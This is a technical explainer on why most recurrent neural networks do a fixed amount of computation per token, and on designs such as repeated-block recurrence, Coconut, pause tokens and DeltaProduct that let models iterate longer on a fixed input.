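# Why most recurrent neural networks cannot compute for longer at inference time, and the recurrent-depth designs that can

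## Recurrent networks, depth and computation at inference time

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from each element to the next. The hidden state holds what the network has computed so far. RNNs suit ordered data, such as speech or text. Most language models now use transformers instead, but newer recurrent networks have revived interest in RNNs because they need less memory than transformers on long inputs.

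Most RNNs do one round of computation per input element, however easy or hard that element is. If the last word of a question makes it difficult, the network still does only one more round before answering. Other designs run the same layers repeatedly over a single input, so they can compute for longer when the input is hard.

### Weights, layers and tokens

A neural network does arithmetic on lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as one that turns negative results into zero. A deep network has many layers, each working on the output of the previous one. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over a huge number of examples, until the outputs are right more often. The weights normally stay fixed afterwards.

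A language model is a network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are whole words, while a long German noun such as "Energieinhalt" may take three. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with lower probabilities for "your" and "that". A chatbot writes all its text one token at a time, by picking a token according to these probabilities, appending it, and running the model again on the longer text. In the textbook's example, after "all" is appended, the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

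### Two ways to read a sentence

A simple RNN takes the same five words in order. It starts with a hidden state of zeros and looks up the list of numbers, or vector, that stands for "So". It multiplies that vector by a table of weights W, multiplies the old hidden state by a second table U, adds the two results and applies a simple function g. The outcome is the new hidden state. In the notation of Jurafsky and Martin, where xₜ is the vector for word number t and hₜ the state after reading it:

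hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

A third table of weights turns the state into probabilities for the next word. When the network reads "long", it repeats the same calculation with the same tables, but the old state is no longer zero and now contains some information about "So". After "for", the state can in principle hold information about all five words, and the network uses it to predict the sixth. Because the network updates its state once per word, it cannot make a sixth update until it receives a sixth word.

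A transformer passes no such state from word to word. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as a set of columns, one for each token, each with 12 to 96 or more stacked blocks that contain several layers. The token's vector passes through every block once, from bottom to top, and a final layer then converts it into probabilities for the next token. Attention moves information between columns by adding up the vectors of earlier tokens, with more weight on those that matter for the current token. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", attention gives "chicken" and "road" high weights when computing the vector for "it".

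Attention sums over more tokens as the text gets longer, but every token goes through the same number of blocks, whether it is a comma or the answer to a difficult calculation.

### Why the order of steps matters

A large transformer does a great deal of arithmetic for each token, but most of it happens in parallel. Some problems instead need many steps in sequence, each using the result of the last.

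Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen in sequence between an input and an output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines it precisely by breaking a network down into elementary operations that each take at most two numbers. The depth of a breakdown is the length of its longest path from input to output, and the depth of the network is that of the shallowest breakdown of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Finding the shallowest breakdown is usually infeasible, so researchers count the steps on the longest path of one they can write down, which gives an upper limit on the network's depth.

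Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Steps in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply (1), apply the simple function (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply (1), add four numbers (2), apply the function (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

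Four numbers can be added in two steps by adding two pairs at the same time and then adding the two sums. With enough processors, eight numbers take three steps and a thousand take ten. Addition is a wide problem, so parallel hardware solves it quickly.

Other problems cannot be shortened in this way. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells that are each on or off and generates new rows from it. Each cell in a new row depends on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours, so there are eight possible patterns, each with its own rule. To find out whether a given cell is on in row 1,000, you have to work through the earlier rows. A thousand processors can fill in a single row very quickly, but they cannot start on row 500 before row 499 exists.

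A network could substitute width for depth by using a lookup table to skip rows, but the table soon becomes impractically large. A cell ten rows down depends on 21 cells of the starting row, so the table needs about two million entries. A cell a hundred rows down depends on 201 cells, so the table would need more than 10⁶⁰ entries.

Sudoku is a more familiar example of the same contrast. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled independently, while in a hard one, each blank can be filled only after others. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much total work as solving one hard one, but adding processors speeds up only the easy ones.

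Liu and colleagues conclude that a transformer making a single pass through a fixed stack cannot solve such problems in general. They list RNNs, repeated layers and written reasoning among the methods that can. Their argument assumes, as most complexity theorists do, that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions have no fast parallel ones. It also concerns the worst case. Many instances that come up in practice may have a parallel shortcut, and an approximate answer may be good enough. A fixed-depth model may therefore still answer a particular question correctly, but more parallel work will not let it solve every question of this kind.

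Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, at no more than 4,490 steps at its maximum text length, and that of the 27-billion-parameter version at no more than 11,662. Longer texts raise these limits very little. For the small model, each doubling of the length adds eight steps.

In an RNN, the longest path of computation can run along the sentence as well as up through the layers, so depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. This is an advantage over a transformer on long inputs, but the number of extra steps depends on the length of the text. Length is a poor guide to difficulty, since a ten-word question can need far more steps than a page of small talk.

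### Spending more computation on an answer

Inference is the use of a trained model to produce an output from an input. Inference-time computation is the computation done at this stage, and it can be increased in several ways without changing the weights. One way is to have the model produce many answers and keep the best, which adds computation but does not increase the number of sequential steps behind each answer. The usual way to increase that number is a chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer.

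Raschka, who has written a book on building reasoning models, gives an example in which a user asks for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model tries 5 and 5, calculates that their product is 25, then tries 3 and 7, checks that they meet both conditions, and answers. A transformer makes a full pass through its layers for each token of this scratch work, and each pass can use the tokens written before it. A result from the top layer can therefore re-enter the bottom layer as text. Writing a hundred tokens raises the limit on sequential steps about a hundredfold.

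Developers have mostly added depth by having their models write more reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, still works this way, as Raschka points out. The depth of a single pass has grown slowly over recent years in open models and closely follows the number of layers, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The alternative to writing more reasoning is to apply the same block of layers several times to the same input, which is called recurrent depth. This multiplies the block's depth by the number of repetitions, and the model doesn't have to write any text in between. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling depth this way would equal years of growth at the recent pace.

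### A claim about what RNNs cannot do

In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (July 2025), Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues claimed that most modern RNNs cannot be used for thinking longer because they "only update their internal state with new information". They wrote that RNNs with recurrent depth "still lack mechanisms for explicit verification", by which they mean the ability to estimate how good the current answer is and use that estimate to decide when to stop or which of several answers to keep. They argue for their own model, which is trained to score how well a candidate answer fits its input.

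"Thinking" is a loaded word for this, and they define it narrowly. They borrow the psychologists' distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slow, deliberate reasoning, but say plainly that their models do not reproduce the full range of the human kind. What they measure is the improvement in results when a model spends more computation on a problem than the minimum it needs to produce an answer. If P(F) is the model's performance with F runs of the network, and F₀ is the minimum number, the measure is the average over problems of

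P(F) / P(F₀) − 1

The score is the relative gain in accuracy, so a model that gets 40 percent of answers right with the minimum computation and 50 percent with more scores 0.25. A model that can run ten times as long but gets no more answers right scores zero.

Gladstone and colleagues limit their claim to "most modern RNNs", citing as examples Mamba and RWKV, two recent recurrent architectures for language. They concede in a footnote that RNNs "can theoretically support dynamic computation" and that specialised exceptions exist. Elsewhere they name one, the Universal Transformer of 2018, as an RNN that can vary how much it computes. Their summary table, however, has a single row for RNNs, with crosses for dynamic computation and verification, which implies a stronger claim than the text makes.

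The other, more important restriction is that Gladstone and colleagues mean the computation used for each single prediction, which for a language model is one token. A chain of thought is therefore not a counterexample to their claim, because it adds computation to the answer as a whole but not to any individual token. An RNN can write out its reasoning just as a transformer can, with each written token fed back as input for another update.

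They draw the line there for three reasons. Written reasoning must compress every intermediate result into discrete tokens. It is also a procedure applied to the model's output, and they would prefer an ability built into the network and learned during ordinary training. Finally, each token gets the same fixed amount of computation, so one step too hard for a single pass can spoil the whole chain. Only the last objection bears directly on depth, and it has less force when the model can split a hard step into several easier ones and write those out.

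The restriction is fair as a statement about architecture, but it means that "cannot think longer" applies only to the network between one token and the next. A system built on an RNN can still use more time in other ways. What counts as one prediction also depends on the task. A network that fills in a Sudoku grid may output the entire solution at once, in which case the computation for that one prediction is all the computation it does on the puzzle.

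## Reading new input versus iterating on a fixed input

A network can reuse its weights on the next piece of input or on the same input again. An ordinary RNN reuses them on the next piece, which is recurrence over the sequence. If f stands for the whole update, the state after element number t is

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The network applies f once per input element, so a text of T tokens produces exactly T updates, each with a new token as input.

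A network with recurrent depth receives the whole input x first. An encoder e converts it into numbers, and a block of layers g then updates a state s over and over:

sᵣ₊₁ = g(sᵣ, e(x))

Here r counts iterations, not words. Since x stays the same, the equation sets no stopping point, and whoever runs the network chooses the number of iterations. An output layer turns the last state into an answer.

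Feeding e(x) into the block at every iteration is called input injection. Simpler designs use the input only to set the starting state and then iterate on the state alone. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2022) gives the block a fresh copy of the problem at each iteration, because errors can build up when a network feeds its output back to itself thousands of times. The block can use the copy to restore any information about the problem that the state has lost.

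### Steps left after the last word

An RNN's computation gets deeper as the text gets longer, but the RNN does most of that computation before it has read the whole question. The last word passes through each layer only once.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, count the layers of a network that has one encoder layer, a repeated block of four layers and three output layers. Ten iterations give 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44 layers. The same count for an RNN with two recurrent layers and one output layer comes out very differently:

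| Network | Layers from first element to answer | Layers from last element to answer |
|---|---|---|
| RNN, 10 words | 12 | 3 |
| RNN, 1,000 words | 1,002 | 3 |
| Repeated block, 10 iterations | 44 | 44 |
| Repeated block, 20 iterations | 84 | 84 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the compute budget of most RNNs is "inextricably tied to input length". Gladstone and colleagues raised much the same objection four years later.

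### Why an ordinary RNN seems unable to think longer

The claim that most modern RNNs cannot be used for thinking longer needs three premises:

1. The network makes one update per input element.
2. The updates end when the input ends.
3. Training has never rewarded further updates, so they would not help.

A standard RNN updates its state once per input element. People stop the updates when the input ends, but the equation does not require this. The function f takes a state and an input, so a programmer can keep calling it after the last element by supplying some value for xₜ. The obvious candidate is the last element again.

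Gladstone and colleagues also argue from computability. A model that runs a fixed number of steps per prediction cannot be Turing complete (able to run any program) for that prediction, even with unlimited external memory. They apply this to RNNs that update only on new sequence information. Repeating an input removes the fixed limit, so the argument no longer applies, but extra steps help only if they do useful computation. An update might be too simple to compute anything new however often it runs, or it might be capable of more but not trained to do it.

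### Repeating the last input

The smallest linear RNN has a single number as its state and the update h = 0.5h + x. Starting from zero and feeding in x = 1 again and again gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. At 2 the update changes nothing, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, which makes 2 a fixed point. With x = 3 the states are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6. After k repeats the state is

hₖ = 2(1 − 0.5ᵏ)x

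which is x multiplied by a number that depends only on k. If the task were to find out whether x is prime, multiplying it by 1.75 would be no help.

A real network has read other words before the last one, so its state doesn't start from zero. Repeating the last word amplifies that word and erases what the network kept from the earlier ones. Suppose the state starts at 8, all of it from the earlier words. Feeding in x = 1 repeatedly gives 5, 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375, again approaching 2. Each repeat halves what remains of the 8, so after ten repeats less than a thousandth of it is left.

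With a vector as the state, the update is h = Ah + Bx, where A and B are tables of weights. After k repeats,

hₖ = Aᵏh₀ + (I + A + A² + … + Aᵏ⁻¹)Bx

where h₀ is the state before the repeats and I is the table that leaves every vector unchanged. If A is stable, meaning that multiplying by it over and over shrinks any vector to zero, the part with h₀ disappears and the state tends to

h = (I − A)⁻¹Bx

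A fixed point satisfies h = Ah + Bx, which rearranges to (I − A)h = Bx. In the one-number example, A is 0.5 and B is 1, so h = 2x.

A full matrix A can mix the numbers in the state with one another, so repeating the step may do more than rescale them. But after any given number of steps k, the state is still one fixed matrix applied to h₀ plus another applied to x. A network with those two matrices as its weights would reach the same state in a single step.

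### Gates, stacked layers and nonlinear networks

Many modern RNNs keep the update linear in the state, for reasons to do with fast training, but compute its coefficients from the current input. Zhao, Wu and Kong (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning without Attention*, give the update of Mamba-2, the second version of Mamba, as

Hₜ = aₜHₜ₋₁ + Zₜ

The state H is a table of numbers. The gate aₜ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state is kept, and Zₜ is the new content. The layer computes aₜ and Zₜ from the current token alone.

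If the token repeats, so do the gate a and the added term Z. With a gate of 0.9, the state contains Z after the first update, 1.9Z after the second and 2.71Z after the third, approaching 10Z. The old state falls below half its size after seven repeats. With a gate of exactly 1, the old state doesn't fade and the multiple of Z grows without limit. The gate makes the state depend on the token in a more complicated way than before, but the layer computes that dependence on the first reading, and further readings only rescale the result.

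Stacking layers lets the network do some new computation when a token repeats, because only the bottom layer receives the same input each time. The bottom layer's output changes while its state settles, so the layer above receives a slightly different input at each repeat and computes new gates and new content from it.

Repeating a fixed input to a stack of gated recurrent layers allows only a limited kind of iteration, because information moves only upwards. As long as the gates stay below 1, the bottom layer settles, the next layer then receives a constant input and settles too, and so on to the top. Each settled state is a fixed function of the output of the layer below, so even after endless repetition, a stack of L layers ends up with a result that L suitable layers could have computed in one pass.

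Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, found that layers settled in a similar order in a simple gated network whose state always decays to zero without input. They fed a two-layer version 1,000 words of the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, followed by zeros. The first layer retained information for 10 to 20 steps and the second for about 100.

By contrast, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older RNN, has gates that depend on the previous state as well as the input, so its update is nonlinear in the state. Repeating the input x gives hₖ₊₁ = f(hₖ, x), which has the same form as sᵣ₊₁ = g(sᵣ, e(x)). Each repeat applies another nonlinear update to the state, so many repeats can compute things that one cannot.

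A trained LSTM can behave chaotically when it iterates on a fixed input. Laurent and von Brecht trained one with 228 units to predict words, set its input to zero, and ran it from two starting states that differed by at most a ten-millionth in each number. The two runs stayed close for a while, then moved far apart, and neither settled into a repeating pattern. When the input was real words, runs from very different starting states came together after about 70 steps.

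*How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* (2020) reports no chaos in LSTMs trained to generate text. Without input, their hidden state almost always moved to a single fixed point. It isn't clear why the two studies disagree, but neither behaviour makes extra computation useful. If the state is chaotic, the answer depends on when the run stops, and if every run ends at the same fixed point, the state retains nothing of the text. Both experiments used zeros as input, but repeating a word would be a similar test, since a constant input only changes the constants in the update.

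### Training with repeated inputs

The remaining premise, that training has never rewarded further updates, is true of most RNNs, but developers can train them differently. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) trained RNNs to choose how many updates to make between receiving an input and giving an output. Results improved dramatically on four synthetic problems, including adding integers and sorting numbers, but not much on predicting Wikipedia text.

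In *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018) used a simpler method. They trained the network with every input presented a fixed number of times and a flag marking the first presentation. In one task the network received 64 numbers at once, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and had to determine whether the number of 1s was odd or even. A plain RNN with 128 units never learned this. The same network with each input presented twice passed 98 percent accuracy, the threshold for counting the task as solved, after 22,000 training steps.

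In a harder task, the network had to keep a running total of five numbers with up to five digits each. A plain LSTM failed, as did one that received each number twice, but LSTMs that received each number three, five or eight times succeeded. With too many repetitions, training became unstable and accuracy fell after initially rising, perhaps because the sequence of updates had become too long.

So even quite ordinary RNNs can benefit from another update on an input they have already read. However, Fojo and colleagues used the same number of presentations in training and testing, so they did not show that a trained network gains from more presentations than it was trained with. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban does gain from them.

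### Following five pointers

A small puzzle makes the difference between the two kinds of recurrence easier to follow. A table has eight cells, and each contains the number of another cell:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to | 6 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The task is to start at cell 1 and follow five pointers. The chain runs 1 → 6 → 2 → 5 → 3 → 8, so the answer is 8. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), a study of how many written tokens different problems require, calls this task pointer chasing and defines it as applying an unknown function to the number 1 a given number of times.

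In a network with recurrent depth, the table is the fixed input and the state holds the current cell. Each iteration looks up that cell in the table and updates the state to the cell it points to. After five iterations the state holds 8. Following twenty pointers takes twenty iterations of the same block, with no new weights.

An ordinary RNN can follow some of the pointers as it reads. If it receives the task first and then the cells in order, it moves from 1 to 6 when it reads cell 1, and from 6 to 2 when it reads cell 6. By then it has already passed cell 2, and repeating the last entry, 8 to 7, any number of times leaves it there. Reading the entire table again takes it to 5 and then to 3, and a third reading takes it to 8. Rereading the table is a way of iterating on a fixed input, with one full reading per iteration. With a large enough state, the network could instead join the pointers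 into chains for every possible start as it read them, which would take fewer readings but more memory.

If the network receives the table first and the task afterwards, it must store the table and then follow all five pointers in the single update after the last word. Repeating that word would not let a linear layer follow them one at a time, because the table and the current cell are both in the state. A lookup has to use the cell to select from the table, but a linear update can only scale and add them.

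In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained a network on the similar problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point of a graph to another. The network repeats a block in which information can cross only one link per iteration. After training on paths of one to five links, it made no errors on paths of up to eight links, as long as it ran at least as many iterations as there were links. With one iteration fewer than the number of links, it did no better than chance. It failed on paths of ten links however many iterations it ran, although a wider version could solve those too.

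The sharp threshold follows from the one-link rule, so it doesn't show what networks learn without that rule. Chen's other tests suggest a looser relation. Without the rule, on chains of five family relationships described in shuffled sentences, accuracy was 69.8 percent with one iteration and 81.7 percent with twelve.

It is possible to follow pointers faster than one hop per iteration. If every cell replaces its pointer with the pointer of the cell it points to, the reach doubles with each iteration. After the first iteration, cell 1 points to cell 2, which is two hops ahead. After the second, it points to cell 3, four hops ahead, and a hop along cell 3's original pointer leads to cell 8.

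*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a transformer can solve a closely related lookup task with k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that a single layer is enough if it runs that many times. Five hops need four iterations by this method, and a thousand need only eleven. The 2024 paper also gives evidence, based on an unproved conjecture about parallel computation, that the number of layers has to grow at about this rate unless the network is very wide. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore follow far more hops than it has layers, but the number of hops is still limited.

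### Pause tokens

Several methods add computation after the question without clearly belonging to either kind of recurrence. One is the pause token, an extra token that carries no content and only gives the model more computation before it has to answer. In a transformer, a pause token lets the model do more work in parallel but adds no depth. Its input is a fixed learned vector, and attention passes information only from one layer to the next one up, so the longest path from question to answer still goes through each layer only once.

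In an RNN the same token causes another update, so it does add sequential steps. In effect it repeats a constant input. Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling*, tested this by training LSTM language models with one, two or three such tokens after every word. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the text, and left the extra tokens themselves out of the calculation:

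| Text | No extra tokens | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| WikiText-2 | 76.8 | 82.4 | 89.1 | 94.0 |
| Economics textbook | 49.0 | 51.4 | 56.2 | 60.9 |
| Maths problems | 19.8 | 19.8 | 21.0 | 24.4 |

Adding one extra token per word did not improve overall results on any of the four, and adding more made every result worse. Herel and Mikolov suggest that the network may forget what came before the extra tokens, as happened to the 8 in the linear example.

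They also point to individual sentences that improved, but in one of these the additional updates made the wording of the question easier to predict without helping with the division. For "What is the remainder when 8922293 is divided by 263? 18", perplexity fell from 16.8 to 13.1 with the extra tokens. Their word-by-word figures show that the main improvement came at the word "remainder", whose probability rose from 0.06 to 0.39. The probability of the correct answer, 18, fell slightly, from 0.020 to 0.019.

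These networks had the extra updates during training, so training with extra updates is not enough by itself to make them useful. The tasks that Fojo and colleagues used could not be solved without additional steps, but most words in ordinary text need no calculation at all, so training on such text does little to make the steps useful.

### Feeding the last state back in

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which goes further than a pause token. A language model normally turns its top-layer vector into a token, but Coconut uses the vector itself as the next input. Each of these continuous thoughts adds a full pass of depth while the question stays the same.

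This is iteration on a fixed input, and it gives the model more computation before it produces a visible token. It differs from an ordinary repeated block because each thought occupies a new position in the sequence, so it takes up memory and later passes can attend to it.

Coconut's training begins with examples of written reasoning and replaces one written step at a time with continuous thoughts. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that CODI, a similar method, trains a model to give the right answer while matching the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its steps. Both methods depend on written reasoning, whereas Gladstone and colleagues want an ability that a model learns in ordinary training.

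Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, obtained a result closer to that by training on ordinary text. Their model combines both kinds of recurrence. It feeds the top vector for each word into the computation for the next word, as an RNN does, and it can run again on its own last state between words. A 16-layer model trained with zero, one or two extra runs scored 0.789 bits per byte (lower is better) with no extra runs, 0.778 with one and 0.776 with two.

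The gains stopped at two extra runs, the most used in training. The model's score worsened to 0.782 with three and 0.787 with four. A version trained with at most one extra run worsened from 0.783 with one to 0.792 with two and 0.835 with four. Updates without new information can improve a prediction, but in this design only up to the number used in training.

### RNNs that write out their reasoning

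An RNN that writes a chain of thought produces its own input, so its state keeps updating after the user's text ends. In Mamba-2, each written token brings a new gate and new content. The token also carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, which gives even a network of linear layers the feedback it lacks when the same token is repeated. In the pointer puzzle, the model could write 6, 2, 5, 3, 8, following one pointer per token.

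Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built M1, a reasoning model of this kind, mostly from Mamba layers. It is not purely recurrent, since six of its 28 layers use attention. M1 scored 82 percent on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 22 percent on the 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics contest for American high-school students. Its accuracy on the AIME rose when they allowed it to write longer answers.

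Zhao and colleagues trained PromptCoT-Mamba, which is a cleaner test because it has no attention. It could write up to 65,536 tokens per problem and scored 24.6 percent on the same contest, compared with 24.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B, a transformer almost four times its size. It learned to do this from solutions that other reasoning models had written.

These models compute for longer before answering, so the claim by Gladstone and colleagues holds only for each individual prediction, as they intended. Someone who only wants the contest problem solved cares about the answer rather than the individual predictions leading to it.

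Written reasoning also does not remove the limits of a fixed-size state. *Exploring the Limitations of Mamba in COPY and CoT Reasoning* (2024) shows that Mamba is worse than attention at copying from earlier text unless the size of the model grows in proportion to the length of the text. Pointer chasing depends on this kind of copying, because at every hop the model has to retrieve the right entry from a table it read earlier. A transformer can look back at the table, while a purely recurrent model has to carry all of it in the state. The state can easily hold eight cells, but with many thousands, some entries will be missing, and the model can recover them only by reading the table again.

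## Extra steps inside modern linear recurrent networks

Mamba, RWKV and other modern RNNs update their state linearly because this makes them fast to train. During training the computer has the whole text, so a transformer can process all the tokens at once. An LSTM can't, because it needs the state after the first token to compute the state after the second, and so on. Linear updates avoid this wait because any sequence of them can be combined into a single update.

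### The parallel scan

Take a state with one number and the update h = ah + b, where the network computes a and b from the current token. Applying the first token's update and then the second's gives

a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

This is again one number times h plus another, so two updates make a single update with the pair (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂). The computer can work out this pair without knowing h. The parallel scan does so for many stretches of text at once:

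| Token | Its own update (a, b) | After round 1 | After round 2 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 4) | (0.5, 4) | (0.5, 4) | 4 |
| 2 | (0.5, 2) | (0.25, 4) | (0.25, 4) | 4 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (0.5, 5) | (0.25, 7) | 7 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 2.5) | (0.125, 4.5) | 4.5 |

Round 1 combines each token's update with the update of the token before it. Round 2 combines each result with the one two places back. Each pair then covers the text from the first token up to its own, and if the state starts at zero, the second number in the pair is the state at that token. Reading the tokens one by one gives the same states but takes four steps instead of two. Each round doubles the number of tokens a pair can cover, so a thousand tokens need only ten rounds.

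The shortcut fails if the network applies a nonlinear function g after each step. Two steps then give g(a₂g(a₁h + b₁) + b₂), which in general does not reduce to one pair of numbers.

A real state has many numbers, so a matrix A replaces the single number a. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, write the update of most such networks as

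Hₜ = A(xₜ)Hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

The networks differ mainly in the form of A:

| Network | Matrix A |
|---|---|
| Linear attention, a simplified attention that can run as an RNN | identity, so the state keeps everything and adds to it |
| Mamba | diagonal, with a gate between 0 and 1 for each number in the state |
| DeltaNet | I − βkkᵀ, with the vector k and the number β computed from the token |
| RWKV-7 | diagonal plus a correction of similar form to DeltaNet's |

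Combining two updates means multiplying their matrices. For a state vector of 128 numbers, that takes 128 multiplications if the matrices are diagonal and about two million if they are full. However, diagonal matrices limit what the network can compute.

### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first cup. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then those in places 3 and 5, and the ball ends up in place 5. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, the ball ends up in place 3. To follow the cups, a network has to keep track of their current arrangement, one of 120 possible arrangements, and update it at every swap.

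In the standard test of state tracking, the network reads a sequence of rearrangements and reports the combined result after each one. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that several recurrent networks cannot do this for sequences of every length. State-space models are the family of linear RNNs that includes Mamba. The same difficulty arises when following chess moves given only as start and end squares, or when running a program that swaps variables.

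The proof covers networks that use the same matrix A for every token, such as S4, a forerunner of Mamba. It also covers networks whose A depends on the token but is always diagonal, such as Mamba, and networks whose matrices all become diagonal under one fixed change of coordinates. The proof assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the text grows, and that the number of digits per value grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. It also assumes the widely believed conjecture that circuits of constant depth cannot solve every problem that circuits of logarithmic depth can.

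A product of diagonal matrices is a set of ordinary products, one for each number in the state. Constant-depth circuits can compute these products, and so can simulate the entire network. Earlier work showed that transformers have the same limit. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 fall outside the theorem because their matrices are not diagonal, and LSTMs do because their update is nonlinear.

Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on the 60 rearrangements of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps. A single layer of a simple nonlinear RNN was enough for every sequence length they tried, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. The same was true of these three on an easier task with 60 elements, which the theorem does not rule out, so difficulty in learning may be part of the reason.

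A linear update can pass the test if its matrix is general enough. Merrill and colleagues gave S4 a full matrix computed from each token, and one layer then learned the task, still with a parallel scan. The weakness therefore comes from the restricted matrices, not from linearity. It is also separate from the inability to compute for longer, because a network could follow the cups perfectly with one update per token and still have no way to apply a second update to a difficult token.

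### A sign change for DeltaNet

Some linear networks cannot determine whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s, which is an even simpler task than the cups. A single number h is enough state for this task if the network leaves h unchanged on a 0 and replaces it with 1 − h on a 1. Starting from 0, four 1s change h to 1, 0, 1 and 0. This update has a gate of −1, whereas Mamba's gates lie between 0 and 1. With a positive gate and a constant input, the state can only move in one direction, and after enough steps the computer can no longer distinguish one state from the next.

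Grazzi and colleagues proved that non-diagonal networks have the same problem if all their eigenvalues are real and not negative. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions, and for a diagonal matrix they are the gates. Extending Mamba's eigenvalue range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] raised its accuracy from chance to 100% on sequences of up to 256 digits, after training on sequences of at most 40.

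For DeltaNet, the same change means letting β go up to 2 instead of 1. If k is (1, −1)/√2, the matrix I − βkkᵀ with β = 2 swaps two numbers in the state. With β = 1, it replaces both with their average, which erases the difference between them. A single DeltaNet layer with the wider range can therefore apply one swap per token. That's enough if the cups move two at a time, but a single token may also represent a rearrangement of all five.

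### DeltaProduct

Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, let the network make several such updates for each token. DeltaNet treats its state as a memory that returns a value v when given a key k. One update reads the value currently stored under k and moves it towards the new one:

H ← H − βk(kᵀH − vᵀ)

DeltaProduct does this n times in a row, with a separate key, value and β for each step, all computed from the same token. The matrix for the whole token is then a product:

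A = (I − βₙkₙkₙᵀ) … (I − β₂k₂k₂ᵀ)(I − β₁k₁k₁ᵀ)

Moving three cups round in a circle takes two swaps, and so two steps. Any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps. In the experiments, one layer did need two steps for three objects and four steps for five.

Two steps were enough for four objects, although the general theorem suggests three. The 24 arrangements of four objects correspond to the 24 rotations of a cube, and two reflections can produce any rotation in three dimensions. Siems and colleagues examined the trained network and found that one part of it had learned two reflections, with both values of β close to 2 for all 24 arrangements. The keys lay almost entirely in three dimensions. DeltaNet with one step per token failed on four objects even with five layers.

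More steps also helped on ordinary text, but only modestly after accounting for the extra weights. The benefit was clearest on long texts. The three-step version was trained on texts of 2,048 tokens and lost very little accuracy on texts of up to 16,384 tokens.

DeltaProduct's extra steps usefully enrich the update for each token, but the architecture fixes their maximum number. Each step has its own weights for producing a key, so a model with four steps has no weights for a fifth. Reusing a key wouldn't help, because two steps with the same key collapse into one, much as repeated inputs do in simpler linear layers. Two swaps with the same key cancel out. Siems and colleagues point out that the network can skip a step by setting its β to zero, and they compare this to the adaptive computation that Graves trained. But skipping can only reduce the number of steps, and the maximum is the same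 for every token, easy or hard.

DeltaProduct's update also remains linear in the state. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) tests where this linearity matters by turning the permutation test into Python sessions that swap variables and sometimes print one. DeltaNet with the wider range learned to follow the variables and kept following them in longer sessions, while a transformer of the same size failed. Real code is harder because the reader may not know which operations ran. If a program swaps a and b with probability one half, the network has to keep a probability for each possible arrangement. A later print statement rules out some arrangements, and the remaining probabilities must be scaled up to add to 1 again.

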